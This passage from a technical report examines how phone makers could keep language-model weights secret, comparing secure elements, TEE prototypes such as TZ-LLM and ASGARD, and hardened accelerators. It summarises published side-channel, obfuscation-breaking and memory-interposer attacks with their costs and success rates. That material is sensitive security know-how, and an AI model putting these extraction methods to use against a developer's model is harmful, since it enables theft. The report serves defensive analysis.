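Masking, one of the two main defences against power analysis, splits every secret value inside the cipher into random parts, so that no single part depends on the secret. The circuit then has to compute with all the parts and needs a constant supply of random numbers. Published ciphers protected against power analysis have had overheads of between four and a few hundred times the unprotected version. If the lowest figure applied entirely to circuit area, the example model's two decryption circuits would take up the space of eight unprotected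 ones. At a hundred times, they would take up the space of 200.

Masking also tends to add clock cycles, which is a serious problem for general memory encryption. Designers can recover some of the time by using more chip area and more random numbers. For weights that the engine can decrypt in advance, they might accept the delay to save area.

The other defence is to change keys so often that an attacker never collects enough measurements of any one key. In one such design, a tree of keys protects the memory, and each key encrypts at most two different pieces of data, so the cipher itself needs no masking against basic power analysis. On a programmable test chip, the design needed about as much memory and time as existing schemes that detect tampering but don't protect against power analysis.

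That result is much more encouraging than the figures for masking, although a phone would have to match it at tens of gigabytes a second. Unlike ordinary memory contents, the same block of weights is decrypted with the same key for every token, so an attacker can repeat the measurement to reduce noise. The scheme would then be secure only if two different inputs per key were too few for an attack, even with noise-free measurements.

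Companies are working on both defences. The patent *Efficient Side-Channel-Attack-Resistant Memory Encryptor Based on Key Update* explains that systems often need many engines working in parallel to combine high throughput with short delays, and proposes frequent key updates to improve performance. Rambus' *IME-IP-341 Inline Memory Encryption Engine* is a circuit design that SoC makers can license. It can use separate keys for up to 32 regions of memory, and protection against power analysis is optional. A phone maker could therefore buy a hardened engine today, but would still need evidence that it withstands attack inside a particular SoC.

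Apple lists countermeasures against power analysis for the AES circuit inside the Secure Enclave, which handles keys, but mentions none for the Memory Protection Engine. Apple may have left them out of its description, but a difference would make sense because the AES circuit handles small amounts of data, while the Memory Protection Engine has to run at memory speed.

Even a perfect decryption engine protects the weights only until they reach the accelerator. The NPU has to multiply unencrypted numbers, and its power draw and other signals depend on their values. Apple runs the Secure Enclave's processor at a lower clock speed partly to protect it against clock and power attacks. An NPU that has to do 60 billion multiplications a second can be slowed much less.

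### What the profile for secure subsystems would cover

A certificate for form C would have to cover part of the phone's main chip, and a suitable template exists for at least some of this. BSI's *Secure Sub-System in System-on-Chip (3S in SoC) Protection Profile* (2023), which Eurosmart developed, applies the requirements for stand-alone security chips to a protected block inside a larger chip. The block has its own processor, memory, random number generator and sensors for abnormal voltage or clock signals. It must reach at least EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5. BSI's certificate for the profile itself runs until December 2033 (BSI, 2023).

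The certified boundary is the edge of the block. The laboratory does not evaluate the rest of the SoC, which supplies power and passes messages. The profile therefore calls for simple, clearly defined connections between the block and the rest of the SoC.

Working memory can be on either side of the boundary. The profile describes three arrangements:

- Internal memory is part of the block, as in a smartcard.
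- Passive external memory lies outside the boundary and offers no protection, even if the manufacturer packages it together with the SoC. The block has to encrypt everything it stores there and detect changes, replayed commands, old contents and data copied from another device.
- Secure external memory has its own defences and lies inside the boundary, together with its link to the block. The two chips share a unique key, and a laboratory may evaluate the memory separately.

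The passive arrangement suits a language model well. Gigabytes of encrypted weights could sit in ordinary memory chips, and the certificate would still cover their secrecy because only the block could decrypt them. Some of the other requirements would also be easy to meet. Detecting old data requires a record of every change, but weights change only when the developer updates the model. The key-value cache changes at every token, so it would need the full mechanism for detecting old data.

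But the block would also have to do the multiplications itself. If it decrypted the weights and passed them to an ordinary NPU, the certificate's coverage would end at the connection between the two, and the weights would be exposed as in form B.

The profile sets no maximum size for the block, so a developer could in principle include an NPU. But the profile is written for a single self-contained block with a fixed physical layout. If the parts are spread across the SoC, the developer has to describe the arrangement and add its own security requirements. This would probably apply to an NPU that switches between protected and ordinary work, as Apple's does.

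After such a block is certified for one SoC, a developer can reuse the results in another only if the connections stay the same and the chip is made at the same production sites with the same manufacturing technology. These conditions suit a small security block that a company wants to use in many products. But phone makers often redesign their NPUs and move them to newer manufacturing processes, so they would repeatedly need new evaluations.

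The profile lists payment, SIM functions, digital identities, key storage and content protection among its uses. It does not list AI models, though weights could count as user data. Content protection is the listed use closest to hiding weights, because it also keeps a company's data from the person who holds the device.

### Fixing the weights in read-only memory

Several research groups have proposed building the weights into the accelerator in read-only memory (ROM), whose contents the manufacturer sets when it makes the chip. ROM is much denser than a processor's working memory, and circuits next to it can use the weights without fetching them from another chip. The researchers want speed and lower energy use. Their approach would also remove two weaknesses of form B, because no readable weights would cross the phone's circuit board and loading them would not require a file key.

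Space is again the main obstacle. *BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, would need more than 1,000 square centimetres of silicon in accelerators of this type, about ten times the area of a phone's face. Its design reduces the area by using a model whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, and a circuit that stores two of these weights per transistor. Storing 3 billion weights this way would take 1.5 billion transistors.

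*TOM* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,306 tokens a second for its design with a model of 2 billion three-valued weights. Such a model takes up about 0.4 GB, so matching that speed with weights in separate memory would require reading about 1.3 terabytes a second, more than 40 times the 30 GB/s in the example.

A developer cannot change weights in ROM after the chip is made, so the design in *ROMA* (2025) keeps only the general base model there. Ordinary on-chip memory holds the key-value cache and adapters, which are small sets of additional weights that tune the model for particular tasks. The developer can replace the adapters, but they have to reach the chip from outside, so keeping them secret would still require encrypting them and protecting their key.

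None of these designs is a security product. Their ROM would hold the same pattern of weights in every phone, and an attacker who could strip a chip down and image its transistors might read the pattern directly. The chip factory would also have the weights, in its production designs. If someone extracted the model, the developer could not replace it on phones already sold, as it could by sending an update if the model were in flash storage.

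### The three forms compared

The figures in this table are for 3 billion weights at 4 bits each and 20 tokens a second.

| | Form A: model runs in the secure element | Form B: secure element guards the file key | Form C: hardened path to a hardened accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | An ST54M holds 4.5 MB of the 1.5 GB | Enough, because the weights stay in the phone's flash and working memory | Enough, with encrypted weights in ordinary memory |
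| Speed | Nearly 8 minutes per token if the weights pass through the chip's interface | Normal speed, after decryption when the model loads | Continuous decryption at 30 GB/s; feasible for ordinary engines, with large or uncertain costs for hardened ones |
| Certified boundary | Would contain the weights and the whole calculation | Contains the key but not the weights in use | Would have to contain the decryption engine and the NPU; the subsystem profile allows encrypted memory outside |
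| Remaining exposure | A flaw in the certified chip | Readable weights in working memory, on the connections and in the NPU | Signals and faults in the decryption engine and NPU, and flaws that the evaluation misses |

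## Prototypes that run protected models on phones

Researchers have built parts of form C and at least one version of form B, so the overhead of protecting a model can now be measured as well as calculated. All five systems described here ran on development boards or PCs, not on phones. Two of the boards had a phone-like Arm processor with an NPU.

### Why an 8 GB model strains a TEE

Wang and colleagues set out to run a complete language model inside TrustZone. Moon, Kim and colleagues report in *ASGARD* that devices typically reserve 10 to 32 MB of memory for the secure world, but Llama-3-8B needs 8.4 GB, including its working data. Permanently reserving 8.4 GB would leave other apps short, since no phone on the market has more than 24 GB in total. The TEE therefore has to borrow memory when the user asks a question and return it afterwards.

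Borrowing is slow because TrustZone's hardware can protect only eight regions of memory, and each has to be one unbroken block. On a device that has been running for a while, the free memory is scattered, so the operating system first has to move other programs' data out of the way. Wang and colleagues measured how long a straightforward design would take to get Llama-3-8B ready:

| Step | Time added |
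|---|---|
| Start the model software and prepare the tokenizer | 2.3 seconds |
| Clear an unbroken block of memory | up to 4.2 seconds |
| Read the encrypted weights from storage | about 4.2 seconds |
| Decrypt them | 0.9 seconds |
| Total | 11.6 seconds |

After this cold start, the model still has to process the prompt. Without an NPU, a 512-token prompt took 164 seconds. The board's NPU made this stage 12.5 times as fast, but TEEs normally cannot access it.

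The decryption speed also matters for the design of form C. Decrypting 8 GB in 0.9 seconds is a rate of nearly 9 GB a second, which is plenty for loading a model once but well short of the 30 GB a second needed to decrypt the 3-billion-weight example continuously. TZ-LLM, Wang and colleagues' prototype, decrypts each weight only when loading it.

### Loading and decrypting while computing

Because a dense model uses its weights in a fixed order, TZ-LLM can prepare later layers while it computes with earlier ones:

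1. The operating system clears a block of memory next to the blocks that the TEE already holds.
2. It reads encrypted weights from storage straight into the block.
3. The TEE extends TrustZone's protection over the block, which shuts the operating system out.
4. The TEE decrypts the weights.
5. The main processor and NPU use them, while the first four steps continue for later layers.

Until the third step, the operating system can read the block, but the block contains only encrypted data. The TEE also checks that the new block adjoins the old ones and that the file has not changed, because a compromised operating system could misreport either.

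Clearing memory, decrypting and some of the model's arithmetic all compete for the same processor cores. TZ-LLM gives priority to the arithmetic, then to preparing the layer the model needs soonest. It splits long preparation jobs into short ones so that urgent work can interrupt them.

After the model answers a question, the TEE can keep the first layers in protected memory and release the rest, starting with the last layer. The model can then start on the next question immediately while the later layers load. This saves the user time but leaves readable weights in the memory chips between questions.

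TZ-LLM suits dense models better than mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights at a time. It loads every expert, including those it does not need. A 20-billion-weight model like Apple's would therefore take up the full 10 GB of memory, which Apple's design avoids.

### Sharing the NPU between two worlds

Camera and photo apps also need the NPU, so it can't be reserved for the secure world. Each world could have its own driver, the software that controls the device, but this would add a lot of code to the secure world. The driver for the Rockchip NPU on the test board and the parts of Linux it depends on total an estimated 60,000 lines, compared with 17,000 for the whole TEE operating system. Each switch between drivers would also take 32 milliseconds, because the driver taking over has to set up the NPU from scratch.

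Wang and colleagues instead split the work between two drivers. The ordinary driver keeps the job queue and manages the NPU's power, while a driver of about 1,000 lines inside the TEE starts the secure jobs. Each secure job has an empty placeholder in the ordinary queue. When the placeholder's turn comes, the ordinary driver hands the NPU to the TEE driver. The TEE driver blocks software outside the TEE from the NPU's controls, waits for any unfinished job to end, and only then lets the NPU read protected memory. It also numbers the secure jobs so that a compromised operating system cannot repeat or reorder them.

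The operating system can still observe how long each secure job takes and how much memory each part of the model needs. Wang and colleagues accept that this may reveal the model's structure, but not the values of its weights.

### What TrustZone protection costs in speed

The team tested four models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights, each weight stored in 8 bits, on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a single-board computer with 16 GB of memory. They filled much of the remaining memory with other work to make clearing it as slow as possible. The generation speeds in the table come from a separate test with a fixed prompt, and the other results come from three sets of realistic tasks.

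| Compared with | Delay before the first token | Speed of generation |
|---|---|---|
| A simple TEE version with a cold start and no NPU | 76.1 to 90.9 per cent shorter | 0.9 to 23.2 per cent faster |
| An optimised, unprotected version that loads the model from storage | 5.2 to 28.3 per cent longer | 1.3 to 4.9 per cent slower |
| An unprotected version with the model already in memory | 8.1 to 21.2 per cent longer on two sets of tasks; an overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times on the set with short prompts | 1.3 to 4.9 per cent slower |

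The middle row is the fairest measure of how much delay protection adds, because both versions load the model when the user asks a question. Its figures are averages, however, and the increase depends on the length of the prompt. In tests with fixed-length prompts, protection increased the delay by at most 22.3 per cent for 32 tokens and 15.2 per cent for 512, but by up to 55.3 per cent for 128. The processor can clear memory and decrypt while it waits for storage if the prompt is short, or while the NPU is computing if it is long. At medium length, these tasks delay the model's own calculations.

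Once the answer has begun, the system slows generation only slightly. A phone that would otherwise generate 20 tokens a second would generate about 19 at worst, mainly because of the extra communication between the two NPU drivers. Other apps also slow down a little. Scores on a general benchmark fell by up to 6.7 per cent while the system repeatedly cleared memory and processed prompts.

### ASGARD: isolating the model with a hypervisor

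Moon and colleagues used pKVM, the Android hypervisor, to isolate the model instead of TrustZone, partly because chip makers keep the software in TrustZone's secure world proprietary. Their system, presented at a security conference in 2025, runs the model in a protected virtual machine with its own small copy of Linux, so the NPU maker's existing driver works there unchanged.

Standard pKVM gives every device to Android, but ASGARD lets a protected virtual machine take control of the NPU. The hypervisor lets the NPU, but no other device, access the virtual machine's memory. Only one virtual machine can control the NPU at a time. Before reassigning the NPU, the hypervisor resets it to clear any weights from its registers.

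ASGARD also covers delivery and storage of the model. The virtual machine starts only on a genuine device that the owner has not unlocked, and only if the model's developer has signed the virtual machine's software. It then proves its identity to the developer's server and receives the model over an encrypted connection. Before shutting down, it encrypts the model with a key that the platform gives only to that virtual machine, and saves the encrypted copy in ordinary flash storage.

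The slowdown comes mainly from operations that the NPU cannot perform. For each one, the NPU interrupts the main processor, and the interrupt must pass through Android to reach the virtual machine. ASGARD reduces the number of interrupts by grouping these operations where their order doesn't matter. In one small text-generating model, grouping reduced the number of virtual machine exits from 38 to 20 and the slowdown from 33.9 to 3.3 per cent. Across six models, the protected versions ranged from 1.4 per cent faster than the unprotected ones to 6.1 per cent slower. The model that ran faster when protected probably benefited from the grouping, which its unprotected version seems not to have had.

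All six models were small. Moon and colleagues calculated memory use for four of them, and the largest of those needed about 55 MB. The 1.5 GB example model is roughly 27 times that size. The text generator ran for only one step, on a 16-token input. ASGARD's low overheads are therefore weaker evidence about language models than TZ-LLM's overheads are, even though both teams used closely related Rockchip processors.

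Hypervisors also slow other apps, an effect that ASGARD's results don't include. In preliminary tests, Wang and colleagues found that the extra memory checks slowed ordinary apps by 2 per cent on average and 9.8 per cent at worst, for as long as the protection was on. TrustZone slows other apps mainly while the model loads. But a hypervisor can protect scattered pieces of memory, so the phone doesn't have to clear space first.

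ASGARD adds about 2,200 lines of code to a hypervisor core of 12,000. pKVM's certificate does not cover the additions, and a phone maker would have to adapt them to each chip. Moon and colleagues looked at Google's Pixel 6 and concluded that its hypervisor would have to call the TrustZone software to reset the AI accelerator, which would take longer and require more code.

### Keeping only part of the model in the TEE

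Many earlier designs did not use an accelerator inside the TEE. Running a whole model on the main processor inside the TEE can make it up to 50 times slower, so these designs kept only the part assumed to be sensitive in the TEE and ran the rest on an ordinary graphics processor. Software developers protect keys in much the same way, by isolating a small secret from a large program. The approach works for a model only if a small part of it contains its secrets.

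*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on five designs. One hid the last layer, another the first four layers, a third the largest 1 per cent of the weights, and a fourth a random 20 per cent of the layers. The fifth design hid certain simple operations and disguised the remaining layers. The protected models were image classifiers that the researchers had trained by adapting public models, as many app developers do.

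Their attacker could also download public models and query the protected model, with queries amounting to less than 1 per cent of its training data. Combining these with the exposed weights produced copies that were on average 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies made when the TEE hid everything. With no protection, the figure was 4.24. In *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extended study by largely the same team, the figures for the five designs were 3.85 to 4.56, compared with 4.57 for no protection.

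The designs failed because they divided the model after training. When a developer adapts a public model with private data, the changes spread through all its layers, so any part left outside the TEE contains some of them. The public model is also a good approximation of the hidden part. For the four designs with an adjustable share, Zhang and colleagues found that matching full protection against copying would require hiding 82 to 95 per cent of the model's computation on average, leaving little reason to divide it.

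The same researchers propose an alternative, TEESlice, which divides the model before training. It leaves the public model unchanged and adds small private "slices" between its layers. Only the slices learn from private data, and a pruning step removes those that contribute least. The public layers run on the graphics processor, while the slices stay in the TEE.

The data that pass between the two also need protection, because they could reveal what the slices do. Suppose the TEE wants the graphics processor to multiply an input *x* by a public layer's weights *W*. It adds a random list of numbers *r* to the input and sends *x* + *r*. The graphics processor returns *W*(*x* + *r*), and the TEE subtracts *Wr*, which it or the developer calculated in advance:

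*W*(*x* + *r*) − *Wr* = *Wx*

The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number, so the masked input looks random. The TEE uses each mask only once.

Copies of models protected by TEESlice were 1.24 times as accurate as copies made under full protection, a far lower ratio than for the other designs. On average, only about 5 per cent of the computation had to run in the TEE, and the protected models were nearly as accurate as the originals. On a desktop PC with Intel's SGX, a TEE for PC processors, TEESlice processed 41 to 86 images a second, compared with 1.6 to 7.7 under full protection in SGX and 103 to 495 with no protection.

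Li and colleagues extend TEESlice to language models, using private adapters as the slices. This suits a company that adapts an open model such as Llama. It is much less useful to a company that trains its own base model and wants to keep it secret, as Apple does, because no part of the model is public and can be left outside the TEE. That company would have to protect every weight, as TZ-LLM and ASGARD do.

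### Disguising the weights outside the TEE

A developer can also scramble the weights before they leave the TEE, so that the accelerator works with a disguised version and the TEE corrects the result. If the TEE adds a table of random numbers *R* to the weights, the accelerator computes

(*W* + *R*)*x* = *Wx* + *Rx*

and the TEE subtracts *Rx*. If every entry in *R* is random, the disguise is very strong, but then computing *Rx* takes the TEE as long as computing *Wx* itself. Practical schemes therefore use simpler disguises that the TEE can undo cheaply. They change only a few weights, add numbers with a simple pattern, or reorder and rescale whole columns of the table.

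Zhou, Li and colleagues argue in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) that this simplicity is a common weakness. They show that seven published schemes are built from the same four basic operations, and that one formula combining all four can represent each scheme. They tested one attack method on five of the schemes and on the combination, using four models with 86 million to 1.54 billion weights.

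| Protection | Average accuracy of the attacker's copy |
|---|---|
| None | 91.1 per cent |
| Five published schemes | 90.3 to 90.6 per cent |
| All four operations combined | 90.0 per cent |
| Whole model hidden in the TEE | 62.5 per cent |

Changing the disguise regularly can even help the attacker, because each new version of the same weights may reveal something the others hid. Replacing cryptographic keys regularly, by contrast, normally limits the damage.

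Zhou and colleagues propose two further operations, which reduced the average accuracy of copies to about 62 per cent. However, they did not adapt their attack to the new scheme, and they do not claim that it is secure in general. Their unoptimised prototype was also slow. It took 903 milliseconds to run one block of a small language model, of which computation on the graphics processor took about 5. Nearly all the rest was spent disguising data, moving it and correcting the results.

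In both studies of partial protection, the attacker knows which public model the private one was built from. Neither study tests a model that wasn't built from a public one, which might be harder to reconstruct when parts of it are disguised or missing. The studies measured how accurately the copies classified images or text, not whether they reproduced the original weights or could hold a conversation. A copy that performs as well as the original would usually be enough for a competitor who wants a working product.

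### Tying selected layers to a TPM key

*On-Device DNN Model Binding with TPM-Backed Selective Layer Encryption*, a short 2025 paper by Bang and Lee, describes the closest built example of form B. The design is meant to stop a copied model file from working on another device. The developer encrypts a few important layers with a key that never leaves the device's TPM, and leaves the rest of the file readable. When the app loads the model, the TPM checks that the conditions for using the key are met, and the software decrypts the protected layers one at a time. The model then runs on the ordinary processor.

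On a Raspberry Pi 4, protecting two layers of a small image classifier increased the first run from 100 milliseconds to 127, while later runs still took 100. Setting up the TPM session took 31.6 milliseconds, more than the 27-millisecond increase, so the 127 milliseconds probably don't include it. The delay would hardly bother a user either way.

The TPM in this prototype was a program running in the Raspberry Pi's TEE rather than a separate chip, so it had the speed of the main processor and none of a secure element's physical defences. A real chip could be much slower at the same job. The final layer of the standard version of this classifier holds about half a million weights, or 2 MB at four bytes each. At the rate measured for StrongBox on a Pixel 8, encrypting that much data would take half a minute. The main processor would probably have to decrypt the layers instead, as in other versions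 of form B.

The experiment also has the weakness expected of form B. Bang and Lee assume that the attacker controls the operating system, and acknowledge that such an attacker can see the decrypted layers in memory. They describe this exposure as brief, but later runs took no extra time, which suggests that the decrypted layers stayed in memory as long as the model was loaded.

An attacker who copies the model file may be able to use most of it without ever running the model on the original device. Bang and Lee say their method usually selects the last layer and a neighbouring block to protect. Zhang and colleagues found that hiding only the last layer gave almost no protection against someone with a related public model and a little data. Bang and Lee explain why the copied file will not run as it stands, but they do not report trying to retrain the missing layers.

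### Which attackers the prototypes exclude

None of the five systems claims to withstand an owner with a laboratory:

| System | What the attacker can do | Physical attacks | Side channels | Test hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TZ-LLM, by Wang and colleagues | Control the operating system, apps and other programs in the TEE | Excludes attacks on memory | Excluded | Orange Pi 5 Plus board |
| ASGARD, by Moon and colleagues | Control Android, including the less privileged part of the hypervisor | Excluded | Excluded | Board with a Rockchip RK3588S |
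| TEESlice, by Li and colleagues | Control the operating system; use public models and a little data | Excluded | Excluded | Desktop PC with SGX and a graphics processor |
| Extended disguise, by Zhou and colleagues | Record everything outside the TEE; use the related public model and a little data | Treated as a separate problem | Excluded | Computer with a TEE and a graphics processor |
| TPM-bound layers, by Bang and Lee | Read all files and ordinary memory | Excludes invasive attacks | Not discussed for the TPM | Raspberry Pi 4 |

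These limits are reasonable for research on software isolation, and the teams state them openly. Wang et al. and Moon et al. both expect future Arm processors that encrypt memory to protect against some physical attacks.

On this board, a TEE can run a language model of up to 8 billion weights with an NPU and lose less than 5 per cent of its generation speed. Developers can therefore no longer dismiss whole-model protection against malicious software as too slow. The speed on a particular phone would depend on its storage, NPU and drivers.

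The teams measured delays and argued from the design that a compromised operating system could not read the weights. None of them gave a protected device to a laboratory and asked it to extract the model. Speed tests don't show whether a chip leaks its secrets, so an attack on the memory chips could succeed against TZ-LLM or ASGARD even if every number in both papers is correct.

Both systems also depend on the phone starting up correctly, because the start-up code loads the software that isolates the model. The Donjon's fault attack on the MediaTek chip took control at that stage. Nobody has published the same attack on the Rockchip processors used here, but if it worked on them, the attacker would gain control before TrustZone or the hypervisor could protect the model.

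Defences against such attacks would add to the measured overhead. TZ-LLM's overhead of 1.3 to 4.9 per cent covers the handover of an ordinary NPU that reads unencrypted memory. It excludes decrypting the weights for every token, masking the decryption engine against power analysis and hardening the NPU, so it is only a starting point for estimating the overhead of full form C.

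## Measurements of what accelerators and memory leak about a model

The prototype teams did not measure whether their hardware emits signals that reveal the weights. Other researchers have measured this on microcontrollers, graphics processors and main processors, and in 2025 two groups attacked the encrypted memory of servers. None of this work recovered the full weights of a language model, and the largest experiment on accelerators reached fewer than 10,000 weights. The keys that protect an encrypted model are a much easier target than the weights themselves.

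### Why weights are harder to recover than a key

A model is a far larger secret than a cryptographic key, but a thief does not need a perfect copy of it. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) compared the two in a simulation. The simulated attacker had noise-free measurements of a chip's activity and knew the architecture and inputs of the models, which were trained image classifiers.

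| Target | Layers | Size of the secret | Noise-free measurements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES cipher | – | 16 bytes | Fewer than 10 |
| Small classifier, exact copy | 8 | About 550,000 weights | More than 150,000 |
| Small classifier, equally accurate copy | 8 | About 550,000 weights | 5,000 |
| VGG-11, equally accurate copy | 11 | About 9.7 million weights | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18, equally accurate copy | 21 | About 11 million weights | More than 200,000 |

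Rounding explains much of the difference. Changing one bit of a cipher's key alters many bits of the result, but changing a neural network's weight slightly makes only a slight change to the product, which the chip adds to a running total. The simulated chip used 16-bit floating-point numbers, which are 1/128 apart between 8 and 16. If the total is 10, adding either 0.001 or 0.002 leaves it at 10, so nobody measuring the total can tell which was added.

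The data also become less varied as they pass through a classifier, which discards detail. An attacker needs varied data to distinguish one possible weight from another. In the simulation, the number of measurements needed to make a working copy grew exponentially with the number of layers but depended little on the number of weights.

Rounding also helps an attacker who wants only a working copy, because it removes many small errors before they affect later calculations. This is why 5,000 measurements were enough to match the small classifier's accuracy, even though 150,000 were not enough to reproduce its weights exactly.

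Real measurements contain noise, and even a little noise increased the number of measurements needed about a hundredfold. Qaiss and colleagues then estimated a realistic noise level from an earlier experiment on a graphics processor. At that level, 12.24 million simulated measurements of a trained classifier revealed the exact values of 33.9 per cent of the weights in the first layer and 1.7 per cent in the second. The researchers think their techniques are unlikely to work on large language models, some of which have around 100 layers.

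This is good evidence that existing methods scale badly, but it does not rule out better ones. The study also left out integer arithmetic, which might make an attack easier. Phone models often store their weights as small integers, and some software multiplies them in that form. Language models may preserve more variety in their deeper layers than image classifiers with ten categories.

### What experiments on real hardware have recovered

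In 2019, Batina and colleagues were among the first to apply these methods to neural networks, according to *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024). They recovered the structure and weights of small networks on a microcontroller, the kind of simple chip found in household appliances. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) reports that Maji and colleagues later recovered networks from three other microcontrollers.

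Researchers at first recovered only a network's structure from graphics processors. Maia and colleagues used magnetic emissions to do this in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021). According to *CloakLM* (2026), timing attacks on shared server hardware reveal similarly coarse information, such as a model's size or architecture. A phone's owner would gain little from either kind of attack, because the model file normally describes the architecture.

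*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) recovered weights from two of Nvidia's Jetson boards, which run AI models in robots and cameras. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacked tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the multiplication for large models on recent graphics processors. It also tried an attack on a language model running on a desktop graphics card. *Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a 32-bit weight could be recovered exactly from a microcontroller. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) measured a language model on a Raspberry Pi 5 to try to recover its users' words rather than its weights.

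| Study | Device | Model | What the team recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano | EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with millions of weights | 9,564 parameters from two layers | About 86 and 76 per cent exact in the two layers, by a later estimate |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano | EfficientNet-B0 | 316 parameters from one layer | No overall figure |
| *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano, tensor cores | Two-layer image network | The first layer's 288 weights | All 288 |
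| *Kraken* | GeForce RTX 4090 | Llama 3.2 1B | Single weights, with seven neighbours already known | Correct value ranked 1st, 5th and 12th of 5,106 in three examples |
| Fillo and colleagues | Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller | Network of 67 weights | One weight | Exact in 99 per cent of trials with 171 measurements |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5 | Llama 3.2 1B | Generated words and the gist of prompts | 97.2 per cent on 50 chosen words |

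The 9,564 parameters are less than 1 per cent of EfficientNet-B0. Collecting the measurements took ten days, preparing them took another day or two, and the analysis then took about six minutes per weight. At the five minutes per weight that the *BarraCUDA* team reported for 8-bit weights, one computer would need about 28,500 years to analyse the example phone model's 3 billion weights, though many computers could share the work. The team thought that it lacked the resources to extract all of EfficientNet-B0 but that a well-funded company or state would have them.

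That judgement now looks too favourable to the attacker. It assumed that deeper layers would need no more measurements than early ones, but Qaiss and colleagues, whose team included three of the *BarraCUDA* researchers, later found a steep increase. The original experiment was also easier than a real theft because its network had random weights instead of trained ones. According to Qaiss and colleagues, the attack also used the correct earlier weights at each step, so mistakes could not accumulate.

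Of these studies, *Kraken* came closest to extracting the weights of a language model. It used 2 million measurements, taken through glass one metre from the graphics card, to narrow down individual weights in the first layer. The paper describes this as a proof of concept with limited practical use, and says extracting every layer of a model remains a challenge. Llama 3.2 1B has about a billion weights, and the attacker in this test already knew seven of every eight weights that affected the calculation.

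A thief may not always need the whole model, though. Many companies adapt a public model by training a small set of additional weights, and *Kraken* points out that an attacker would then have to recover only those. Part of a fully private model can also be useful. In Qaiss and colleagues' tests, an attacker who had the first few layers needed less data to train the rest of an equally accurate copy.

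The Raspberry Pi experiment shows that a language model running on an ordinary Arm processor emits signals that depend on the data. The attack ranked the correct word among the top 100 of about 128,000 in 67 per cent of cases for words outside the attack's training set. But the attacker used the model's weights, which are public, to interpret the signals. The team had also fixed the processor's speed to get stable recordings. The attack threatens the user's privacy, but the result provides little evidence of how hard it would be to steal a private model.

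None of the experiments in the table used a phone's NPU. An NPU does many multiplications at once, which mixes their signals. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) describes an attack on a highly parallel accelerator that worked only on filters with one input and one output channel. However, keeping an NPU's design secret may not hinder attackers much. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) cites an attack that recovered models with high accuracy from an AMD accelerator whose design is encrypted.

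### Why an attacker would go for the decryption key

If the model file is encrypted, an attacker who recovers its key gets every weight exactly, however large the model is. The simulations suggest that recovering the key is much easier than recovering the weights directly, although noise would make both attacks harder on a real phone.

That is why form C's decryption engine needs hardening even if nobody can yet read the weights from the NPU's emissions. The engine is also easier to protect than the NPU, because it is smaller and engineers have decades of experience in protecting ciphers.

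Software attacks may be easier still. Huang and colleagues list ten representative studies of stealing models from phones, and only two of them use side channels. The other eight analyse the app's files or observe the model as it runs.

### The 2025 attacks on encrypted server memory

Some server processors encrypt their working memory so that customers can run private software on machines they do not control. As Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* explains, the TEEs in these processors promise to keep customers' data private and unaltered. In 2025 researchers defeated several of them with small devices, called interposers, that sit between a memory module and its slot. They published three attacks:

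| Attack | Memory type | Protections that failed | Cost of the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Up to $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including its newer "Ciphertext Hiding" feature | Under $1,000 |

The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. TEE.fail extended these attacks to the latest servers. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), TEE.fail takes about three minutes but requires the attacker to have taken over the operating system's kernel.

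*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the processors' deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. An observer can therefore recognise a repeated value without the key. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the Georgia Tech and Purdue team used this to build a dictionary matching encrypted values to readable ones, for data with few possible values.

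Weights are probably a poor target for such a dictionary, because a 16-byte block of memory holds 32 4-bit weights, which can form far too many combinations to list. The researchers extracted cryptographic keys, some from fully updated machines. These included attestation keys, which a computer uses to prove it is running genuine protected software.

According to The Hacker News (2025), TEE.fail showed that an attacker could use stolen attestation keys to undermine Nvidia's protection for AI workloads and run those workloads outside any TEE. A developer's server that releases a model only after checking an attestation could therefore send all the weights to an unprotected machine. ASGARD relies on a similar attestation.

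Intel and AMD regard these attacks as outside what they promised to protect against. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that the threat models for this kind of server protection have always excluded physical attacks. Intel said after TEE.fail that it still considers such attacks out of scope. SecurityWeek reports that both companies said the same about Battering RAM, and SC Media reports that neither plans to issue a fix for TEE.fail. MediaTek took a similar position when Ledger's researchers took control of one of its phone chips.

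Software updates cannot remove the weakness, because the encryption engine is part of the processor. An older version of SGX for consumer PCs resisted this kind of attack because its encryption changed with every write to memory. Tracking those changes slows a server down, but the slowdown should be smaller for weights, which stay the same while the model runs.

### How far the results apply to phones

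*TEE Anchor* points out that guards and locked doors give a data centre some protection against interposers. They don't help when the attacker owns the device. Nvidia responded to *BarraCUDA* by recommending that users prevent physical access, which also doesn't help a company whose customers may want to steal its model.

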